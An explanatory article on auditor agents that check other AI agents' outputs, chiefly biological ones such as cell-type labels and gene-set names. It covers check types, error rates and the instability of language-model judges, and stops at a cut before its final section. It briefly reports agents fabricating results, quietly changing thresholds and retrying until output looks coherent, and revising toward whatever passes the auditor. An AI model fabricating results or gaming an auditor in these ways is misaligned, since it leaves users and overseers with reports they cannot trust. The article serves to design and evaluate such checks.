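# Auditor agents that check other AI agents' outputs: biological consistency, deterministic checks and cost

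## What is an auditor agent, and what does it check?

An auditor agent is a separate system, usually built around a language model, that checks another AI agent's output before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent as a language model that works over many turns, calls tools and adapts to intermediate results. Developers have written auditors for software tasks, clinical-trial tables and biological data. Biology is a demanding case because an analysis can finish without an error message and still reach a false conclusion.

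Naming cells is a good example. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. Software groups cells with similar activity into clusters, and someone then has to identify the cell type in each cluster. Biologists traditionally compare the cluster's most distinctive genes, its marker genes, with the literature, which can take weeks for a complex tumour, according to *GPTBioInsightor*, a paper on automating the job. A language model can propose a cell type from the same gene list, but it may be wrong. In an example from human fat tissue in *CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method that relied only on a language model called a cluster fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells), while a comparison with measured gene activity pointed to pericytes, which wrap around small blood vessels. Suppose one agent analyses such data and reports "fibroblast",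 and a second agent must decide whether the name fits.

The agent that reports the name is the generator, the AI agent whose output needs checking. The auditor is a separate agent or program that checks the output and returns a verdict. Here it tests domain consistency, which is whether an output agrees with the established facts, data and rules of its field. "Fibroblast" is a real cell type and plausible in fat tissue. The label conflicts only with the genes that these particular cells express. *MAT-Cell* (2026), which proposes another cell-labelling system, attributes part of the weakness of existing methods to the lack of an explicit step for testing whether the observed markers support the proposed label.

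A filter for harmful content does a different job from a consistency check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes guardrails as screening a model's inputs and outputs against content and safety policies. Its examples include Presidio, a tool that finds and redacts sensitive data. Such a filter would let "fibroblast" through because the word breaks no policy, while a consistency check would pass an accurate account of something dangerous. "Guardrail" also has a wider sense that is more useful for auditing, which is any check that sits in the path of an output or action and can stop or change it. An auditor is a guardrail in this sense if the workflow waits for its verdict, but not if it only writes a report for someone to read later.

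Whether the workflow waits matters because errors can pass from one agent to the next. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics* (Branda, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical chain in which a literature agent retrieves a study that does not quite match, a data agent applies a poor threshold and a third agent queries an outdated database. The final answer can seem confident and coherent even though it rests on all three mistakes. This argument is not backed by data on how often such failures happen, but each mistake is an ordinary one.

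### One output, from submission to verdict

To audit the fibroblast label, the auditor needs the label itself, the cluster's marker genes, the tissue and species, and the rules it must apply. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) recommends that every such label stay linked to its marker evidence and to reference atlases, which are catalogues of cells that researchers have already identified. Without those links, an auditor can judge only whether the label sounds likely.

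*CrossAudit* (2026) describes a complete auditing system for scientific work. The generator commits its output in small increments to a version-controlled repository. Before any model reads an increment, scripts check properties such as file format, units and whether a calculation converged. An auditor model from a different vendor then checks the increment against a human-written rulebook. The auditor cannot write to the generator's files, nor can the generator write to the audit reports.

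To check the fibroblast label, a script would confirm that it is on the list of permitted names. A database lookup would compare how active the marker genes are in fibroblasts and in other candidate cell types. A model would read the generator's reasoning and look for markers that contradict it. The auditor might then return the verdict "not supported" and give the reason that pericytes express these genes more strongly.

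Four things can follow from a verdict:

- The output passes, and the next step of the analysis uses it.
- The auditor blocks it, and nothing further down the line may use it.
- The generator revises it in the light of the objection, and the auditor reads the new version. This cycle is the block-and-revise loop.
- The system refers the case to a person.

Working systems combine these. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes CrossAudit, in which a failed script blocks the increment whatever the auditor model concludes. If only the model objects, a project setting determines whether the increment is blocked or the objection goes to a person. A blocked increment returns to the generator for at most three rounds by default. Without a cap, a generator and an auditor that disagree could exchange versions indefinitely at the user's expense. CASSIA, a package for labelling cells,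 has a similar loop. Its developers' PyPI page lists a validator that can send a label back for revision and a separate agent that scores each label from 0 to 100.

A revision can weaken the claim and leave the analysis unchanged. Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, propose this for some outputs. If an association holds in one dataset and no outside data support it, the agent may report the association but may not call it a validated biomarker. This is probably the most useful verdict for a scientific auditor, since so many doubtful results are doubtful only because they are overstated.

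### Three kinds of check

The fibroblast audit used three different ways of reaching a verdict.

- A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same input and is normally ordinary code. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025), for instance, tests whether every cell label comes from a fixed vocabulary and whether there are as many labels as cells.
- A grounded check compares a claim with an outside source, such as a curated database or measured data. CellTypeAgent looks up which of the candidate cell types shows the highest average activity of the marker genes.
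- In a judgement check, a language model decides whether an output is acceptable. MAT-Cell has several verifier agents argue from general biology and the observed markers to a label, then debate their arguments.

These terms overlap because "grounded" describes what the auditor compares the output with, while the other two describe how it reaches a verdict. The check that Chen and colleagues built uses plain code to look up averages and take the highest, so it is grounded and also deterministic, at least until someone updates the database. A model that reads retrieved papers and decides whether they support a label performs a grounded check by judgement.

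Checks written in code are cheap to run and repeatable, but they cover only what someone wrote down. A model can cover more, but it costs more and may return different verdicts on the same input. The cost comes from the backbone model, which is the language model an agent runs on. It reads and writes text in tokens, fragments roughly the length of a short word, and commercial providers charge by the token. Feeding a long analysis to a model therefore means paying for all of it in every round of the audit.

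Code can reliably check percentages in clinical-trial reports. Trial tables print a count with its percentage, and *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a validator that recomputes the percentage from the count and the denominator. If 12 of 48 patients had a headache and the table prints 52% instead of 25%, the validator will always find the error. It can't detect that some of the 48 patients should have been excluded from the table unless another rule compares the table with others in the same report. The framework also lets a language model read the trial's documents and propose points to review, but only code or a human reviewer decides whether something is wrong.

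Deterministic checks reach their limit sooner in biology. *Affinage* (2026), which uses language models to summarize what individual genes do, checks the summaries with ten rules that don't use a model. One rule catches summaries that open by naming a different gene. The paper calls these rules a tripwire for structural failures and doesn't present them as a measure of whether the text is correct. That seems right, because a summary can name the correct gene and cite papers about it but still misreport what they say.

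### Counting hits and false alarms

Auditors miss some faulty outputs and flag some correct ones, and three figures describe how often. The table shows results for a hypothetical auditor that checked 100 outputs, 20 of them faulty.

| | Auditor flags it | Auditor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the auditor flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, here 15 of 23, or about 65%. Of the 77 outputs that passed, 5 are faulty, or about 6%, compared with 20% of all outputs before the audit.

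Precision depends on how good the generator is as well as on the auditor. If *p* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When the same auditor checks a better generator, one that produces 4 faulty outputs in 100 instead of 20, it catches 3 of the 4 and raises nearly 10 false alarms. Its precision drops to about 24%, so about three in four of its objections are mistaken. A person who has to read them all may well stop reading.

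The auditor in *Goal-Autopilot* (2026), a system for running software tasks unattended, is a 60-line script that doesn't use a model. The paper tested it on seven tasks run by a weak backbone model. With the auditor off, three tasks ended in fabricated results, two succeeded and two stalled. With it on, all seven stalled, so it prevented the successes as well as the fabrications. On these tasks, the auditor did no better than a rule that stops everything. *Goal-Autopilot* acknowledges that the script is over-conservative but still judges the trade favourable for weak models, which makes sense if a fabricated result does far more damage than a missing one. When stronger models wrote the plans, the script passed every task in the runs the paper examined.

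Other studies measure only detection. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), language models searched for faults in the test tasks that researchers use to grade AI agents. In one gene-expression task, for example, the reference solution adjusted for the patients' sex, which the instructions didn't mention. Human experts had found 24 faults in 17 tasks. The best single model pinpointed 13 of them (54%), and five models together pinpointed 20 (83%). Another language model decided what counted as a match. Pooling auditors can only raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because every model adds its own mistaken objections along with any real faults it finds. Comparing the results with 24 known faults doesn't measure those false alarms.

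### Safeguards in published biology agents

Biology agents already use many kinds of checks. Ang and colleagues searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, in July 2026 and described what published systems report about their own safeguards. They excluded preprints and did not rank the systems. If a paper did not mention a safeguard, they recorded it as "not reported", which does not mean the system lacked it. The table shows what the main safeguards can establish, according to Ang and colleagues, and what remains open.

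| Safeguard | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted computing environment, limited commands | AutoBA, which plans and runs analyses | The operations ran within set limits, with failures on record | Whether the samples and the comparison suit the question |
| Hidden test labels, fixed performance metrics | Agentomics, which builds predictive models | How well a model predicts under stated conditions | Whether the biology behind the prediction is real |
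| Activity logs with citations | BRAD, which looks for biomarkers | What the agent did and which papers it cited | Whether those papers support each statement |
| Source identifiers and several critic agents | BIOGEN, which interprets gene activity in bacteria | That a reader can locate the source | Whether every sentence is correct |
| Validator agent and quality scores | CASSIA | Whether a cell label is internally coherent | Whether the cells really are of that type |
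| Expert assessment of finished results | CellVoyager, which explores single-cell data | Whether a specialist finds the reading plausible | Whether independent experiments confirm it |

Of the designs in the table, the one with several critic agents is the most likely to make people overconfident. The planner, executor and evaluator may share a model family, training data, prompts or sources, in which case they can all agree on the same wrong marker gene. Ang and colleagues value such critics mainly because they let a human reader see the intermediate checks.

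An auditor that checks only finished outputs can also easily miss retries. Agents repair their own failed runs. Fixing a file path is harmless, but an agent may also change a quality threshold or the number of clusters and try again until the result looks coherent. If the system keeps only the last run, the auditor receives a clean analysis with no trace of the alternatives. The review therefore recommends recording such changes as scientific decisions and running a new check after each one. It does not recommend a check after every computational step, which would slow the work and add to its cost.

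Ang and colleagues propose five gates instead of a single pass or fail. The execution gate tests whether the computation finished properly, the design gate whether the data can answer the question, and the inference gate whether the statistics are sound. The biological gate checks for support from controls and established knowledge, and the external gate checks for evidence from outside the original analysis. Ang and colleagues present the scheme as a proposal that needs testing, and nobody has yet shown that it catches more errors than ordinary review.

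Their hypothetical single-cell case shows why the gates are separate. An agent compares patients with healthy donors and reports an immune-cell state specific to the disease. Every command has run, the marker plots look plausible, and the execution gate passes. But all the patients' samples were sequenced in one batch and the healthy donors' in another, so the difference might come from the disease or the batch. The agent has also counted individual cells as independent observations when many came from the same donor, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. The design and inference gates therefore both fail. Changing the cluster settings would not help, so the proper verdict is to withhold the disease claim and report that these data cannot separate disease from batch.

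## How is an agent's output checked against biology?

An auditor checks an output against biology by comparing it with what biologists have already measured or written down. For an agent that works with gene data, the output is often a name for a group of genes or a group of cells.

A gene set is a list of genes that seem to work together, such as the genes that become more active in a tumour that resists treatment. The list is of little use until biologists know what the genes do together. They usually start with gene-set enrichment analysis, which tests whether the list overlaps with catalogued sets of known function more than chance would explain. Many of these sets take their names from the Gene Ontology, a curated catalogue of gene functions such as "limb morphogenesis" and "thiamine transport".

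Single-cell annotation, the naming of cell clusters as in the fibroblast example, depends on marker genes. A gene is a good marker only if one cell type uses it much more than others do. In *GreenCells*, a database on plant cells, high-confidence markers appear in more than 25% of a cluster's cells, and that share is more than 2.5 times the share among other cells.

### GeneAgent, from draft to second check

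*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that names gene sets and checks the names it produces against databases. Every step uses the same language model, GPT-4. The model first receives the list of genes and drafts a name for their shared process and several paragraphs on what the individual genes do.

GeneAgent then breaks the draft into claims, short statements that it can check against a database. One example is the claim that six genes, including ERBB2, FGFR2 and KRAS, are involved in RTK signalling, which carries growth signals into a cell. The auditing module queries outside databases using the gene symbols from the claim. It leaves the proposed function out of the search, so the results are less likely to favour the draft.

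The module can reach 18 databases through four web services. Two of them, g:Profiler and Enrichr, run enrichment tests and return the five best-matching functions from their catalogues. A third retrieves gene records and papers from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Wang and colleagues wrote the fourth, which covers diseases, protein parts, protein interactions and protein complexes. GPT-4 reads the results and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.

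GeneAgent next keeps or changes the name and rewrites the paragraphs to match. The module then checks the claims about single genes in the revised text and tests the name again. The two rounds use somewhat different evidence, since the module mostly uses the enrichment services for names and the gene-by-gene services for the paragraphs. GeneAgent then uses the second report to rewrite the text a final time.

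This check is grounded in database entries from human curators, but GPT-4 decides which service to consult and judges whether the entries support the claim.

### Hiding the answer from the auditor

Testing such a system is awkward because the databases it consults also supply the test questions. One test gene set came from the Gene Ontology entry "regulation of protein oligomerization". g:Profiler contains the Gene Ontology and returns that name when given those genes, so an auditor with access to g:Profiler could score perfectly by copying its answer.

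Wang and colleagues therefore masked the relevant source in each test. They disconnected g:Profiler when they tested gene sets from the Gene Ontology. For sets from the Molecular Signatures Database (MSigDB), they removed that database's Hallmark collection from Enrichr. With g:Profiler disconnected, GeneAgent wrongly called the oligomerization set "protein sorting and lipid transport". GPT-4 alone was also wrong, calling it "intracellular protein transport".

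The masking has gaps in two smaller experiments. In one, GPT-4 used GeneAgent's audit reports to list functions for 56 MSigDB gene sets. About 81% of its terms matched the significant terms from g:Profiler, compared with 56% without the reports. But the masking Wang and colleagues describe for these sets leaves g:Profiler connected, so the reports could already contain the terms that counted as correct.

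The other experiment used seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells, with the correct names taken from KEGG, a database of biological pathways. GeneAgent matched two of the names perfectly, including "Rap1 signaling pathway". KEGG is available through both g:Profiler and Enrichr, and Wang and colleagues describe no masking for this experiment, so GeneAgent may have looked up the correct names. Such a lookup would be useful to a biologist, but it makes the experiment weak evidence of how the auditor handles unfamiliar genes.

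Wang and colleagues also point out that all their test datasets appeared after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. This is weaker protection than it seems, because a 2023 release of the Gene Ontology contains many much older entries that GPT-4 could have read about.

### What the audit changed

The main test covered 1,106 gene sets: 1,000 from the Gene Ontology, 56 from MSigDB and 50 from NeST, a map of protein groups in human cancer. Wang and colleagues compared each proposed name with the true one using MedCPT, a model that represents biomedical text as lists of numbers. Names with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a similarity score of 1 means the two match. The baseline was the same GPT-4 with the same drafting prompt but no audit.

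| Result | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, Gene Ontology | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Mean similarity, NeST | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| Mean similarity, MSigDB | 0.722 | 0.736 |
| Names scoring above 0.7 | 545 | 614 |
| Names scoring above 0.9 | 104 | 170 |
| Names scoring 1.0 | 3 | 15 |

Across all the sets, the mean score rises from about 0.69 to 0.71. This gain is small compared with the standard deviation of the scores, which is about 0.17 in the Gene Ontology sets. The gain is statistically significant, but with more than a thousand gene sets, even a slight improvement will be significant.

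The closest matches improved more. Names scoring above 0.9 differ only slightly from the correct name, such as "thiamine transport and metabolism" for "thiamine transport". The audit produced 66 more names in this range. Names scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 are usually too broad. In that range, 303 of 402 Gene Ontology sets had a name closer to a parent category than to the correct entry. Even after the audit, about 44% of all names scored 0.7 or lower.

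GeneAgent made 15,903 claims about these gene sets and checked all but 55, which contained no gene names to look up. It marked 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and reached no clear verdict on the remaining 7%. The claims without full support came from 794 gene sets, and GeneAgent made revisions for 703 of those sets, nearly two-thirds of the whole collection.

The gain of 0.02 is small for so much revision. Many of the changes may have improved the explanatory paragraphs, which the similarity score doesn't measure. Others may have made a good name worse, and the totals don't show how many changes were of each kind.

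People also reviewed 132 claims from ten randomly chosen NeST gene sets and judged 122 of the module's verdicts correct, or 92%. They compared each verdict with the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, so a verdict that matched the evidence could count as correct even if a database was wrong or had nothing on a gene. The 92% therefore measures how well GPT-4 read the evidence, and fewer of its verdicts may be biologically true. The review also doesn't separate the ten errors into false claims that passed and true claims that failed, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

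Wang and colleagues examined three poor results and found that GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because the databases did not cover it. It also endorsed wrong names after consulting a database that did not suit the claim.

Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent only with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model would probably draft fewer false names, leaving fewer errors to correct against the databases, and it might also read the evidence more accurately. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to what the same design would achieve today. A later section covers ablations, which can test whether the critic itself causes such gains.

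### Testing the label "B cell"

An auditor can check cell labels against the cells' own data. *Objectively Evaluating the Reliability of Cell Type Annotation Using LLM-Based Strategies* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents LICT, a software package in which five language models propose labels for each cluster of cells. GPT-4 then lists 15 marker genes for each proposed label, and code passes the label if at least four of those genes are each active in more than 60% of the cluster's cells.

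A gene normally counts as "active" in a cell if sequencing detected at least one copy of its RNA there, and *The effect of background noise and its removal on the analysis* also uses this definition. The measure is rough because sequencing misses much of the RNA in each cell, and stray RNA from damaged cells can make an inactive gene look active.

Suppose a model labels two clusters "B cell", the type of immune cell that develops into antibody producers. Cluster 1 is actually T cells, another type of immune cell. Cluster 2 is B cells from a lymphoma patient whose treatment targeted CD20, the protein made from the gene MS4A1. The surviving cells have little MS4A1 activity and are unusual in other ways too. The numbers below are invented.

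| Marker gene for B cells | Cluster 1: share of cells | Cluster 2: share of cells |
|---|---|---|
| CD79A | 3% | 86% |
| CD79B | 7% | 74% |
| IGHM | 2% | 66% |
| CD22 | 2% | 48% |
| CD19 | 1% | 35% |
| MS4A1 | 2% | 9% |
| CD27 | 72% | 21% |
| The other eight genes | all below 60% | all below 60% |
| Genes above 60% | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Verdict | Rejected | Rejected |

The rejection of cluster 1 is correct because its single passing gene, CD27, is also active in many T cells. The rejection of cluster 2 is a false alarm, since the label is right and the cells are in an unusual state. Lowering the requirement to three genes would fix this case but would also let more wrong labels through in other clusters.

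When a label fails, LICT tells the models which markers were active and which weren't, gives them ten more of the cluster's distinctive genes and asks for a new label. Ye and colleagues found that one round helped and further rounds added little.

The tutorial for LICT applies the rule to 2,000 cells from stomach tumours, with a stricter threshold of 80% of cells. Seven of the 12 clusters went back for revision. All five models had labelled one of these as B cells, but only CD79A and MS4A1 passed the threshold. Other prominent genes, such as FCRLA and CD37, also fit B cells, so this looks like a false alarm. After the revision, three models kept the label, GPT-4 changed it to "memory B cells" and Claude changed it to "naive B cells". The two new labels contradict each other, because a memory B cell has already met its target and a naive B cell has not.

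### Where the marker list comes from

The counting in LICT is deterministic, but a language model supplies the list of genes to count. If the list is wrong, the code will apply the wrong standard without flagging an error.

This happened in the LICT tutorial. When asked for markers of plasma cells, the antibody producers that develop from B cells, GPT-4 returned its B-cell list. Plasma cells switch off several B-cell genes, including MS4A1, so a correct "plasma cell" label could easily fail. Later, when asked for markers of "hepatocytes", or liver cells, it returned a list for cells that line the intestine. Each list matches, row for row, the one GPT-4 had just given for a different label on the same cluster, so it had probably copied its previous answer. In the next round, it returned a different and much better list for "plasma cells", so the same label was checked against a different standard.

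A marker list can also be unsuitable even if every gene on it is accurate. For the broad label "T cells", GPT-4 named CD4, CD8A and FOXP3, which mark different kinds of T cell, so few clusters would express most of the genes on that list. In the tutorial, a cluster that all five models called T cells had only two active markers and went back for revision.

A check can also miss a marker simply because of its name. The gene MS4A1 encodes the protein CD20, and expression data normally use the gene's name. If the model writes "CD20", a simple search finds nothing and the marker counts as absent. To prevent this, the tutorial's prompt includes an instruction to give alternative names, but GPT-4 followed it only some of the time.

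The rule can also miss errors, because it doesn't test whether a gene is specific to one cell type. In the tutorial, ACTA2 and PDGFRB are on the lists for both fibroblasts and mural cells, the family that includes pericytes. A cluster of pericytes that expressed those two genes and two widespread genes from the fibroblast list, such as VIM and SPARC, would pass as fibroblasts, the same mistake as in the fat-tissue example. ScType, another labelling tool, handles this better. According to *Transcriptional impacts of substance use disorder and HIV*, it gives less weight to unspecific markers and lowers a label's score when genes that should be silent are active.

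Ye and colleagues also used their rule to compare LICT's labels with those of human experts where the two differed. In data from a human embryo, 50% of LICT's labels passed, compared with 21.3% of the experts'. In connective-tissue cells from mice, 42.9% of LICT's labels passed and none of the experts' did. Ye and colleagues conclude that LICT was more reliable than the experts on these datasets.

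The comparison was unfair to the experts. LICT's models could revise their labels after receiving data on which markers the cells expressed, but the experts could not, and the labels were then graded with the same kind of test used in the revision round. In about 14% of the embryo data, both of the conflicting labels passed, so the rule couldn't settle the disagreement. The rule shows whether a label fits a list of genes, which is useful evidence but a weak basis for overruling an expert.

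### Comparing candidates in a database

CellTypeAgent compares several labels with one another instead of using a fixed pass mark. The language model proposes three cell types in order of preference, and code looks them up in CELLxGENE, a public collection of more than 41 million cells of 714 types. The expected gene activity comes from these measured cells rather than from a language model.

Chen and colleagues score each candidate cell type by adding its points from four rankings. One is the model's own order of preference. The other three come from a database and rank candidates by how active the marker genes are in that cell type and tissue, what share of its cells express them, and how active they are across all tissues. With three candidates, first place is worth 2 points, second 1 and third 0. Suppose the model ranks fibroblast first and pericyte second, while all three database rankings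 put pericyte first and fibroblast second. Pericyte then scores 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 and fibroblast scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. Because the database rankings can outweigh the model's, the right answer can win even if it was the model's third choice.

The evaluation covered 303 cell types from 36 tissues in nine datasets and treated the original studies' labels as correct. CellTypeAgent agreed with those labels more often than the language model alone in every dataset. It also did better than CELLxGENE alone. In the fat-tissue example, CELLxGENE alone scored mural cells, pericytes and muscle cells almost equally, with the broader label, mural cells, slightly ahead. The language model's shortlist contained only one of the three, which made the choice easy.

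The database check helped weaker models more, raising the performance of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, by 5.1%. But when Chen and colleagues added passages from papers or summaries of each gene to the prompt, the model relied on them too heavily and its labels got worse. A text search also misses the marker genes that many papers list only in figures or supplementary tables.

CellTypeAgent always chooses one of the three candidates, so if the true cell type isn't among them, the database can only help it choose the least wrong label. A rule like LICT's could be useful here, because the best of three labels can still fit the cells badly.

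The test may also overstate the system's performance. Chen and colleagues describe no masking, and one source of test data was Tabula Sapiens, a large public atlas of human cells. CELLxGENE collects data of this kind, so it may have contained some of the cells it was used to help label.

### Checks that stop at the file

Some systems have a "check" agent that does no biological checking. *BioMaster* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long bioinformatics analyses with four agents, which plan the work, run commands, repair failures and check the output of each step. The check agent confirms that every expected file exists, is in the right place, is not empty and has the right format and name. If a file fails, the step runs again.

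These checks are useful because one empty file early in a ten-step analysis can ruin every later step. BioMaster completed 47 of 49 test tasks, while a single agent with access to the same information completed 24. A task counted as complete if at least one of up to five attempts ran without errors, produced valid files at every step and followed a workflow that a bioinformatician considered suitable. Completion did not require accurate results.

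Su and colleagues give an example of an error that can go undetected. A script for analysing gene functions expected numerical gene identifiers from a single system, but the previous step had produced a mixture of gene symbols and identifiers from both mice and humans. The file existed and had content, and every step ran to the end, but the script could not match many of the genes and the result was not scientifically valid.

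CellTypeAgent and BioMaster therefore protect against very different failures:

| | CellTypeAgent | BioMaster's check agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | Three proposed cell types | The files from each step |
| What it compares them with | Measured gene activity in known cells | The files named in the plan |
| Error it can catch | "Fibroblast" for a cluster of pericytes | A missing, empty or misnamed file |
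| Error it can pass | A cell type missing from the shortlist | A well-formed file with the wrong biology in it |

A small trial also suggests this. Five people with no bioinformatics training used BioMaster to group cells and find genes whose activity differed between groups. Their groupings agreed with an expert's at a median of about 0.75, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement, and their top genes overlapped with the expert's by roughly 85%. The differences came mainly from settings, such as how strictly to filter out poor-quality cells, which can be unsuitable even when every file is in order.

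Su and colleagues place subtle biological errors outside the system's scope and warn against confusing a completed run with a correct one. A few lines of code could still catch the mixed identifiers by testing whether every gene in a file belongs to one species and one naming system, provided someone has thought of that rule beforehand.

### Findings that no database contains

Databases describe what people have already studied, so an auditor that depends on them is least reliable when the finding is new. This is why GeneAgent rejected some correct names. Wang and colleagues note that gene sets with strong matches in existing databases have often been analysed thoroughly, and that researchers increasingly work on sets with little overlap with known functions. Those researchers have the most use for an automated assistant, but the databases contain little information for checking its output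 on their gene sets.

Cell types present the same difficulty. *MAT-Cell* describes marker databases as incomplete for rare cell states, diseased tissue and comparisons across species. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* attributes the difficulty of naming new or rare brain cells to incomplete markers and scattered literature. It reports accuracies of 77% on mouse data and 74% on human data for BRAINCELL-AID, a multi-agent system that combines literature searches with a specially trained model.

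Finding a match in a trusted record is stronger evidence than failing to find one. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that look for invented citations, notes that an exact match is enough to show that a reference is real, while showing that one is invented takes more work. The problem is worse in biology. Almost every published paper has a record somewhere, but a true fact about a gene may have none because nobody has studied it yet.

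If an auditor flags every claim the database does not confirm, its false-alarm rate is at least the share of true claims missing from the database. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the auditor flags 9 of the false ones. If the database covers 95% of the true claims, the auditor also flags the 4 or 5 true claims that are missing, and about two-thirds of its flags are correct. If the same auditor checks claims on a subject where the database covers only half of the true ones, it flags 45 true claims, and about one in six of its flags is correct.

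In a block-and-revise loop, these false alarms can remove new findings. If the auditor objects to a correct but unfamiliar name, the generator may replace it with a familiar one that passes. The final report then looks better supported than the draft, even though it has lost the new finding. A log of rejected drafts would at least let a person recover it.

GeneAgent has a "refuted" verdict but none for claims that the databases don't cover, and adding one would help. If a database shows that a gene does something incompatible with the claim, the auditor has good reason to block it. A missing entry is little evidence either way, so the auditor would do better to ask for weaker wording or refer the claim to a person. This matters most for gene sets and cell types that few people have studied, because searches for them normally find nothing.

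Other designs don't use a fixed table of markers. *CellMaster* (2026) describes an agent that interprets a cluster's distinctive genes together with information about the dataset. MAT-Cell's verifier agents also rely on a language model's general knowledge of biology. Both can propose a cell type that a marker table leaves out, but they again check the output against what a model recalls, which can be wrong. This is how the LICT tutorial ended up with a list of intestinal genes as the markers for liver cells.

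## How much of an audit can be deterministic?

Developers who call an audit deterministic may mean that its verdicts are repeatable, replayable or correct. A verdict is repeatable if the same input always produces it, and replayable if someone can reach it again months later from the log alone. Ordinary code usually gives repeatable verdicts, and good records make them replayable, but neither ensures that they are correct.

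Suppose a script checks whether each gene an agent names is a real human gene by accepting any name made up only of capital letters and digits. It passes BRCA9, which doesn't exist, and rejects C9orf72, a real gene whose mutations can cause motor neurone disease. It makes both mistakes on every run, so rerunning it won't expose them. Looking names up in the official list of gene symbols would fix both, but the list changes, so the log would also have to record which version the script used.

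A log can preserve a model's verdict and its stated reasons, but running the model again on the saved input may give a different verdict. A partial remedy is to ask the model small factual questions, save its answers and compute the verdict from them in code. Anyone can then rerun the code on the saved answers and get the same verdict, even if the model would answer the questions differently next time.

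### Why a model changes its verdict at temperature zero

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token before one is chosen. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical scores would produce identical text.

The scores can differ slightly between runs, however. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A provider's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists this as one of three likely causes. The second is that some models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, and other customers' requests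 can affect which ones. The third is that providers spread requests over different generations of hardware. Ayyagari takes these causes from earlier work and measures only their combined effect.

Such small differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. If one token leads to "supported" and the other to "not supported", the verdict flips. A different token early in the model's reasoning can also flip the verdict, because everything the model writes afterwards builds on it.

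*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026) measured how often this happens. Two OpenAI models repeatedly judged which of two answers was better on 29 tasks. The flip rate was the share of verdicts that differed from the model's most common verdict on that task. At the default temperature of 1, with 50 trials per task, the flip rate averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, with ten trials per task, it fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The instability was concentrated in a few tasks. GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 22 of the 29, but on one task it gave its most common verdict only half the time.

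Some of those flips may come from the order of the answers. The main experiment showed the two answers in random order, and the temperature-zero run repeated that comparison, so a model that favours whichever answer comes first would pick a different answer when the order changed. Yagubyan also chose pairs of good answers, which makes close calls common. An output with an obvious error should cause fewer flips.

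In Ayyagari's September 2026 study, four models compared the same saved answers ten times at temperature zero, always in the same order, so order could not explain any differences between runs. The comparisons came from two public test collections, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
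| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's, because Ayyagari measures the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. If nine out of ten runs return "A" and one returns "B", Yagubyan's flip rate is 10%, but 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so Ayyagari's is 20%.

Again, most comparisons were stable. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and within that group about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. The true rates may be higher than those in the table because Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from reusing stored responses, which could explain part of Haiku's consistency. Haiku may also be consistently wrong, since the study did not compare its verdicts with human ones.

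The flips mostly cancelled out in the overall results. When a judge repeated the whole test, no candidate model went from beating the baseline to losing against it, or the reverse. An auditor doesn't get this benefit, because the workflow acts on each of its rulings separately. However, both studies tested judges that chose the better of two answers, not auditors that look for errors, and newer models may have different flip rates.

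In a block-and-revise loop, unstable verdicts make it easier for a faulty output to get through, because the generator needs to pass only once. If an auditor blocks a certain faulty output on 80% of runs and the generator submits it unchanged three times, the output has about a 49% chance of passing (1 − 0.8³), assuming the runs are independent. Code can prevent this by reusing the old verdict when the new version is identical to the rejected one, but a version with one changed comma would be audited again and could pass.

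Taking a majority vote over several runs makes verdicts more stable. At the default temperature, a single verdict in Yagubyan's data matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and a vote over 11 trials matched it about 95% of the time. Such a vote requires 11 audits per verdict, and it cannot correct an error that the model makes on most runs. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so the exact prompt belongs in the log along with the model's version.

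### Moving the judgement into code

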